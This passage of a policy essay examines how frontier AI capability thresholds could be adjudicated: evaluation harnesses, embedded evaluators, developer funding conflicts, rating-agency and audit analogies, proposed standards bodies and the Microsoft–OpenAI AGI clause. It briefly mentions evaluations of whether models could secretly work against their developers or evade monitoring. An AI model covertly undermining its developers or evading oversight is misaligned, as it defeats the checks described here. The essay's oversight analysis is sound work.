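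Whoever writes a threshold of this kind therefore needs to choose the scoring rule before anyone tests the model. If some defensible rules put the model above the threshold and others put it below, as they would here, the adjudicator should find that the level "cannot be ruled out".

In September, ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, tested Astra with two different harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own context management, which controls what information the model keeps in view during a long task.

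The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats their models alike. It also makes it harder for a developer to claim a milestone by tuning its software to the test. But a safety threshold usually concerns what a skilled user could do with the model. The higher score is a better guide to that if an attacker could obtain or build similar software. For this purpose, an evaluator who used only the standard harness would have put Astra's score 37 percentage points too low. To find out what a model can do at its best, outside evaluators may need help from the company they are checking.

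The Frontier Model Forum says in its report on third-party assessments that a lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. With agreed standards, METR would have known how to score cheating and ARC Prize would have known which harness to use for which purpose, but the standards would not show whether the resulting scores reflect the real world.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real work, and that at an 80% success rate OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. His findings are a good reason not to take the "71 hours" figure literally. They are less reassuring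 about thresholds for misuse, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model. Outsiders also cannot collect the internal data themselves and have to rely on the developers for it. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

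### Do developers act on the findings?

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, four researchers tried to count how often developers respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of those they could assess, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

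For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response by the company. A response counted only if the company had documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or tighter access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action by policymakers in only one case.

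The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A developer may fix a problem quietly or without crediting the outsider, and the study would count both as no response. But an adjudicator looking at the public record can't tell a problem that was quietly fixed from one the company ignored. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the remedies, modelled on those in industries such as food, transport and finance. Even requiring developers to answer each finding in writing would help.

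### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. Embedding could solve SecureBio's problem by letting evaluators study a model during training instead of days before its release.

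Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises Accenture access comparable to an employee's, to do work that includes testing models and their safeguards. It forecasts that each company will invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work. It was also in talks with METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a business interest in promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release.

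Also on 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an industry group. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. A developer should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements known.
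3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings after a time-limited redaction process, and to speak to the board directly.
4. Developers should not be able to punish them for unwelcome findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. They should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff.

If Accenture's other work with Anthropic counts as significant, the partnership fell short of the first condition from the start.

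On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could meet this commitment by having an auditor review its procedures but not decide whether any model had reached a capability threshold.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom linked their dismissal to their dealings with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was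 my job". Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said she was dismissed over access to an executive's email.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also said the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment. The public statements don't establish who is right, but the dispute matters for embedding either way. Evaluators depend on employees to mention things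 the evaluators wouldn't have thought to ask about, and employees may mention less if they fear for their jobs.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, whose assignments ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
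- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and will also assess the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

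None of these assignments is to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The evaluators may come across relevant evidence, but OpenAI will still decide by itself whether a model is High or Critical.

Outside evaluators also have less access than employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in the same article that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

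Apollo's right to publish also has limits, which are quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

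### Is access enough?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to these arrangements in its title. An evaluator can spend months in a developer's offices without seeing the records that matter, or can see them but be unable to publish what they show. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Korbak, criticizing OpenAI, argues that embedding auditors works only if they have the access of an employee, not of a contractor hired for a particular job. He regards the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

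The companies reply that embedding is new and has no agreed standards. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Anthropic argues that access lets evaluators find blind spots and verify that a company is keeping its commitments. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations but has not done what Altman promised.

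Mowshowitz seems right on both counts. OpenAI's terms fall well short of the Evaluator Forum's fifth condition, and its assessors may miss what the unapproved employees know. But access can produce evidence that nothing else would, as it did in METR's study of Anthropic. Apollo's right to report a refusal is also useful, because readers who know what OpenAI would not confirm can give the conclusion less weight.

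### No power to bind

No outside evaluator could issue a binding ruling on a frontier model in late 2026. Anthropic kept responsibility for the safety of its models when it announced the Accenture partnership, and OpenAI's framework leaves the decision with its executives. The signatories of the Evaluator Forum's letter described embedding as a complement to other kinds of oversight and did not ask for the power to make binding rulings. Illinois will require large developers to commission outside compliance audits from 2028, according to MINT Research, but a company can comply with its obligations while misjudging its model.

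Evaluators can still disagree with a developer in public. METR did so over Anthropic's research threshold five days before the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether METR's view influenced the decision.

Making such findings binding could backfire while access remains voluntary. If an evaluator's ruling could block a release, the developer would have more reason to pick a lenient evaluator or give a strict one less time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can already "almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He thinks changing this will take laws that make outside evaluation compulsory and specify how extensive it must be.

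## Can an adjudicator be independent if the industry pays for it?

A law requiring outside evaluation would still have to specify who pays for it. Developers are the obvious choice, since they have the money and create the risk. In a similar arrangement, companies that borrow from investors have paid for their own credit ratings for half a century, and many people blame this for part of the 2008 financial crisis.

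### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. The top grade is triple-A, and bonds below a certain middle grade are called junk.

John Moody began publishing ratings of American railway bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors in a book. An agency that flattered borrowers risked losing its readers. In the early 1970s the large agencies began charging the companies and public bodies that issued the bonds instead. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) offers several possible reasons, including that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, and that issuers were keener to reassure buyers after the Penn Central railway went bankrupt in 1970.

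Regulation had also made ratings valuable to issuers. From 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from holding speculative bonds, and used the rating agencies' manuals to determine which bonds were speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, made the amount of capital that brokers must hold depend on ratings from a short list of approved agencies. A regulated investor might now need a bond to have a high rating even if the investor thought the agency's analysis was worthless. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls such ratings "regulatory licenses".

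A ruling on an AI model could become a licence in the same way. If a law allowed a developer to sell a model only after an evaluator had ruled "not reached", the developer would want that ruling whether or not anyone believed it. Compulsory evaluation would therefore give evaluators more power and developers more reason to influence them.

### Shopping for the best opinion

In ratings shopping, an issuer shows a planned security to several agencies, hears roughly what grade each would give, and hires the most generous one. The other agencies earn little or nothing, and investors see only the published grade.

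Letting issuers choose which rating to publish inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models agencies whose errors are as likely to be harsh as lenient. Because issuers publish the best opinion they receive, the published ratings are too high on average. The effect is larger for complicated securities, on which honest opinions differ more.

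The same arithmetic applies to capability levels. Suppose a model has reached a threshold and each evaluator, working honestly and independently, has a 20% chance of missing this.

| Evaluators hired | Chance that at least one rules "not reached" | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

If a model has reached the capability level, a developer that hires three evaluators and publishes only the report it prefers has almost an even chance of getting a favourable one. If it has to publish all three, the public will almost certainly see a warning. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real evaluators use similar tests and their mistakes overlap. Treating a single finding of "reached" as decisive would also cause more false alarms. If each evaluator had a 10% chance of raising one, three independent evaluators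 would have a 27% chance of raising at least one. A public register of every evaluation a developer commissions, with each entry made before the results arrive, would prevent most shopping for favourable reports without changing who pays.

A register would do less about catering, in which an agency relaxes its own standards to win business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) looked for signs of shopping and catering in collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts divided into slices of differing risk. Slices rated triple-A by both of the two largest agencies defaulted more often than slices rated triple-A by only one. If shopping were the main problem, the slices with one triple-A should have done worse, since the other agency had perhaps refused. The result suggests that the agencies were matching each other's leniency.

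### How much did the payer matter?

The cleanest evidence comes from the years when the two largest credit rating agencies charged different people. Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once it charged issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest.

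This is good evidence that the payer affected the grades. It doesn't establish that the higher grades were wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before.

The record on mortgage securities looks much worse. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave triple-A ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year. It gave the rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, while only six private-sector American companies held it in early 2010.

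There is a serious argument that these figures mostly reflect bad forecasting. The commission found that Moody's models took too little account of a possible steep fall in house prices, and that the agency had no model specifically for the combined risks of subprime loans until late 2006. A security can also be downgraded without investors losing money on it. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked payments on American home-loan securities without government backing. They found that those rated triple-A had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, and called the misrating modest.

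Modelling error explains less about CDO ratings. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the triple-A portion larger than its own model justified. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades. A faulty model alone would not explain why the agency overrode it so regularly in the issuer's favour. The agencies probably had both poor models and a reason to depart from them when the results were unwelcome.

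The agencies' defence was that their reputations were worth more than any client's fees. Whether that holds depends on three quantities. Let B be the business an evaluator loses by giving an unwelcome ruling, R the damage it suffers if a miss comes to light, and q the chance that a miss does come to light. Let p again be the probability that the model has reached the threshold. Leaving false alarms aside, ruling "reached" costs the evaluator B, and ruling "not reached" has an expected cost of pqR. It will prefer to rule "reached" when:

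p > B/(qR)

If B is 1, R is 20 and the chance of exposure is one in two, the cut-off is 1/10, the same as the public's in the earlier example. It rises to 1/2, the developer's cut-off, if the chance of exposure falls to one in ten. Reputation therefore works best when misses are often exposed and no single client matters much.

Ordinary corporate bonds come fairly close to this, because there are thousands of issuers and everyone can see a default. White points out that mortgage securities were different, because a few investment banks brought the rating agencies a lot of business. Rising house prices also hid the agencies' mistakes for years. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market, because there are few developers and an adjudicator's mistakes can stay hidden.

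### An experiment with pollution auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many factories to commission a yearly pollution audit. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for a new system, which ran for two years and made several changes at once:

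- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, meant to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because auditors now reported high readings to the regulator.

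Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported more truthfully about factories in the new system while still making those that hired them directly look better than they were. So incompetence can't have been the main cause of the false reports, and the improvement didn't come mainly from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the formula, random assignment and central payment reduced B, while repeat measurements raised q. Because these changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though central payment seems very unlikely to have achieved all this without checking. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015.

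### What could work with few developers and few evaluators?

Central payment should transfer best to frontier AI. A developer that pays into a common fund can't reward or punish a particular evaluator, and a fixed fee prevents evaluators from competing by cutting corners. But a fund with few contributors is fragile. If five developers contribute equally, any one of them can remove a fifth of the budget by leaving. The fund would need a compulsory levy or multi-year commitments.

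Random assignment is harder to use with AI evaluators than with factory inspectors, who can measure one chimney as well as another. A team that specialises in biological weapons can't simply replace one that studies deception. If only two teams are qualified for a task, each will soon be dealing with the same developers again. Having somebody other than the developer choose between them, even by simple rotation, still helps because it prevents developers from shopping for a favourable evaluator.

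Repeat checks are easier in one respect because there are few models. If five developers each released four major models a year, checking a fifth of the 20 would require four second opinions. But while a chimney's emissions can be measured directly, a second team that also fails to draw out a model's ability may have made the same mistake as the first. Repeat checks would also use up the time of experts who are already scarce.

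Even if a neutral body pays evaluators, they may not want to offend a developer they could later work for. A pollution auditor has many possible employers, but for someone skilled at testing frontier models, the best-paid jobs are at the developers.

### Who pays AI evaluators now?

METR said in 2025 that it relied on donations and took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it had accepted free model access and computing credits. Commercial evaluators charge developers. Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, earns money from AI companies and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work inside the company, as described earlier.

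The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that payment must not depend on the findings prohibits payment for a favorable result, but an evaluator can still have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had one even without a contract that rewarded a triple-A rating, because they knew that a strict agency might not get the next job.

Refusing fees is therefore a partial safeguard, because the loss B in the formula can be a loss of access instead of money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access one release at a time. A developer could shop among unpaid evaluators by choosing which ones to invite.

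### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, put forward the most detailed plan for an industry-funded adjudicator in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises brokers in the United States. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

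Hassabis wanted the new body's board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download their models. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members should be the majority, alongside members from industry and government. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract first-rate specialists and pay for large amounts of computing.

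The process would have these stages:

1. The body sets benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and updates them as abilities improve. Models below that level are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models with the body for up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
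4. Once the tests have proved themselves, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The developers would help design the first tests. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

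This body would write the thresholds, produce much of the evidence and give the ruling. In the final stage, a failed test would keep a model off the market, and the proposal includes no appeal. The proposal also creates one label that developers would rather avoid and another, frontier status, that they might claim too early because of its prestige. Axios quotes Hassabis describing frontier status as a "prestige kind of asset".

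The voluntary scheme's time limit of "up to" 30 calendar days is about 21 working days, barely more than the AEF-1 standard's 20. But that is a maximum, so a developer could allow only four days, as SecureBio had with Astra, and still comply. Because the review happens before release, it would also miss models that a developer uses only internally.

### Would it be independent enough?

Support for the idea was unusually broad. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive among its supporters, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. But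 Amodei wanted a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, to hold that power.

Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that FINRA favours the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", which would warn investors about them. It labeled none in the first year, according to research by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn describes. SLCG used public records of complaints and regulatory problems to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it isn't a neutral critic, and a new power may take time to use. Even so, this is the most relevant example because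 it is close to the failure that matters for AI, in which a body has the authority to say that someone has crossed a line but doesn't use it.

Putting more independent people on the board might not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA already requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests gradually change and the board loses sight of public priorities. Nguyen and colleagues, who include two former senior US government AI officials, also compare developers funding their own evaluators to issuers paying for credit ratings.

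Their solution is to separate what the money pays for:

- Only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested".
- Developers would pay for shared testing tools, which every evaluator could use.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations.

They also want agreements to tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models used internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. This would address both lost income and lost access. It is less clear who would supply the neutral money, or whether there would be enough. Their plan also leaves open who gives the final ruling when evaluators disagree.

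Defenders can reply that industry money need not disqualify an adjudicator, since drug companies' fees help pay for the American medicines regulator. Public oversight can also limit a self-regulating body. The law professor Andrew Tuch stresses in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* that FINRA can write its own rules but the SEC must approve them. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) allows self-regulating bodies a narrow role but thinks they cannot replace public oversight. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory, with independent audits of whether companies met its standards.

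Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but suspects it may be the closest thing the current administration will accept. This political argument is reasonable, but it works only if the resulting body keeps the public oversight that makes FINRA more than a trade association.

### A standards body without the government

At first the government seemed likely to be involved. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported in July that the White House was reviewing a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Hassabis had hoped the body he proposed would be operating before the end of the year.

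The plan then stalled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, officials had drafted an executive order, but the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight.

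The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, would do less than Hassabis proposed. According to 李, it is meant to support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The founders hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources to do enough.

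Accreditation could be the most important of these tasks. In 1975 the SEC decided which agencies' ratings counted. Under SAFA, an organisation set up by developers would decide who is qualified to audit them, and could exclude a strict evaluator without having to overrule it. The experts surveyed in 2024 favoured accredited outsiders, but they probably didn't have in mind accreditation by a body that developers had set up. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Advisers like her might make the standards stricter, but her involvement would also bring METR, a leading independent evaluator, closer to the companies it evaluates.

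Aidan Gomez, the head of the rival AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone, according to Le360. According to the same article, even a purely private body would need a law, partly to protect its members from accusations of operating a cartel. Competition law normally forbids companies from jointly deciding whose model may go on sale or agreeing to slow down together. Unlike FINRA, SAFA had no federal statute behind it. Meta and many open-source developers were also not expected to be among the first companies SAFA assessed, so strict assessments could restrain its founders but not some of their rivals.

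iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported on 4 December that, under the separate White House accord of 29 September, the companies had promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee would meet by 31 January 2027 to assess their compliance. Unless the committee takes over the hiring, each company will pay an auditor of its own choice, as bond issuers do and as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

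## Could a panel of experts give the verdict?

A company that hires its own auditor has little reason to choose a strict one, but when two companies have opposing interests in a ruling, each wants to stop the other from controlling it. For almost seven years, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft, one of its main investors, that made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim that OpenAI had built AGI.

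### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI said then that it meant to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that phrase through later versions of the deal. The 36-page contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the judge told jurors that the lawsuit "isn't a technical case", The Information reported.

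OpenAI's board alone decided when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licences excluded such a system, according to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI could therefore end a right that Microsoft had paid for. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes this as the only risk to Microsoft's access through 2030. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025).

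A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. As Willison recounts, The Information reported that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so this test would probably have protected Microsoft for years.

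A profit test is less objective than it sounds. The reported wording was about the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned, so somebody would still have had to forecast OpenAI's business. Profits also depend on prices, costs and competitors, so a company could earn $100 billion from a product well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn much less because a rival undercuts it.

### The panel that never ruled

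OpenAI (2025) announced the panel in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still declare AGI first, and the panel would then verify the declaration. Several rights depended on the result:

- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
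- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

With the 2032 date, Microsoft had much less to lose from a declaration, since it would keep access to the models either way. OpenAI would still have gained from an early declaration, because it could have stopped sharing revenue and sold through other cloud companies sooner.

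Under the published terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The panel could reject a premature claim, but it couldn't find that OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it. This suited Microsoft, which was worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early and had little to lose if OpenAI reached it and said nothing.

The companies never published who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, or what criteria and procedure they would use. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised most of these omissions within days. It also noted that Altman had recently called AGI "not a super useful term", and that OpenAI had described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That view is hard to reconcile with a contract under which rights change on a particular day. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said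 in a joint statement that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but did not explain either.

Two months later the companies amended the deal again. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, "as far as I can tell", and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the wording the same way.

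They are probably right about the payments, but this is an inference, because the announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. It also leaves out Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel may still have a role there. There is no public record of OpenAI declaring AGI under the contract or of the panel ruling on anything.

The companies seem to have solved most of their problem by replacing a disputed event with fixed dates. Fixed dates work for deciding how long one company should pay another, but they wouldn't work for a safety threshold, because nobody knows in advance when a model will become dangerous.

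### Expert determination or arbitration?

A contract can send a question like this to a private decision-maker in two main ways. In expert determination, the parties agree to accept a specialist's answer to a defined question, such as what a company's shares are worth. In arbitration, they submit a dispute to a private tribunal that works much like a court and can decide questions of law as well as fact. These are the usual rules in England, where the distinction is well developed:

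| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The expert can investigate alone and rely on personal knowledge, unless the contract says otherwise | Each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case and answer the other's |
| Reasons | Only if the contract requires them | Expected, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Appeal | Very limited, mainly for fraud or answering the wrong question; many contracts add "manifest error" | Courts can intervene over jurisdiction or serious unfairness, and sometimes over a point of law |
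| Enforcement | The winner sues for breach of contract | Courts enforce the award, in most countries under a 1958 treaty |

Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, draw a similar distinction. They ask whether the contract appoints a specialist to settle a factual question or gives someone the wider powers of a judge.

An "expert panel" that "verifies" a declaration sounds more like expert determination, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't make this clear or define "verify". The panel might have to decide for itself whether a system is AGI, or only whether OpenAI's board had reasonable grounds for thinking so. Suppose the members think it 40% likely that the system is AGI, but accept that a sensible board could have put the figure higher. They would reject the declaration if they had to decide for themselves, but might approve it if they only had to review the board's grounds.

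Expert determination is quick and private, which suits a dispute between two companies that both agreed to it. A manifest-error clause would add little protection, since a mistake about AGI would rarely be obvious. These features are a weakness for a safety threshold, because the people a cyberattack would harm never agreed to the process, and a ruling without reasons gives them no grounds for accepting it. Finality is also risky because better tools can make a model more capable after the ruling. A safety panel should therefore have to give reasons, and somebody should be able to reopen a ruling of "not reached" when new evidence appears.

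### Are five experts better than one?

The usual argument for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose each of five experts is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

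If five experts are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority verdict is right about 84% of the time. But experts read the same papers and would see much the same test results, so they would probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time all five share one judgement, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The panel's accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.84, or about 77%.

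| Panel size | Independent judgements | One shared judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | Approaches 85% |

When experts share that much of their judgement, adding more of them could not raise the panel's accuracy above 85%. Having a different team run a second set of tests could help more than adding four experts who read the results of the first set.

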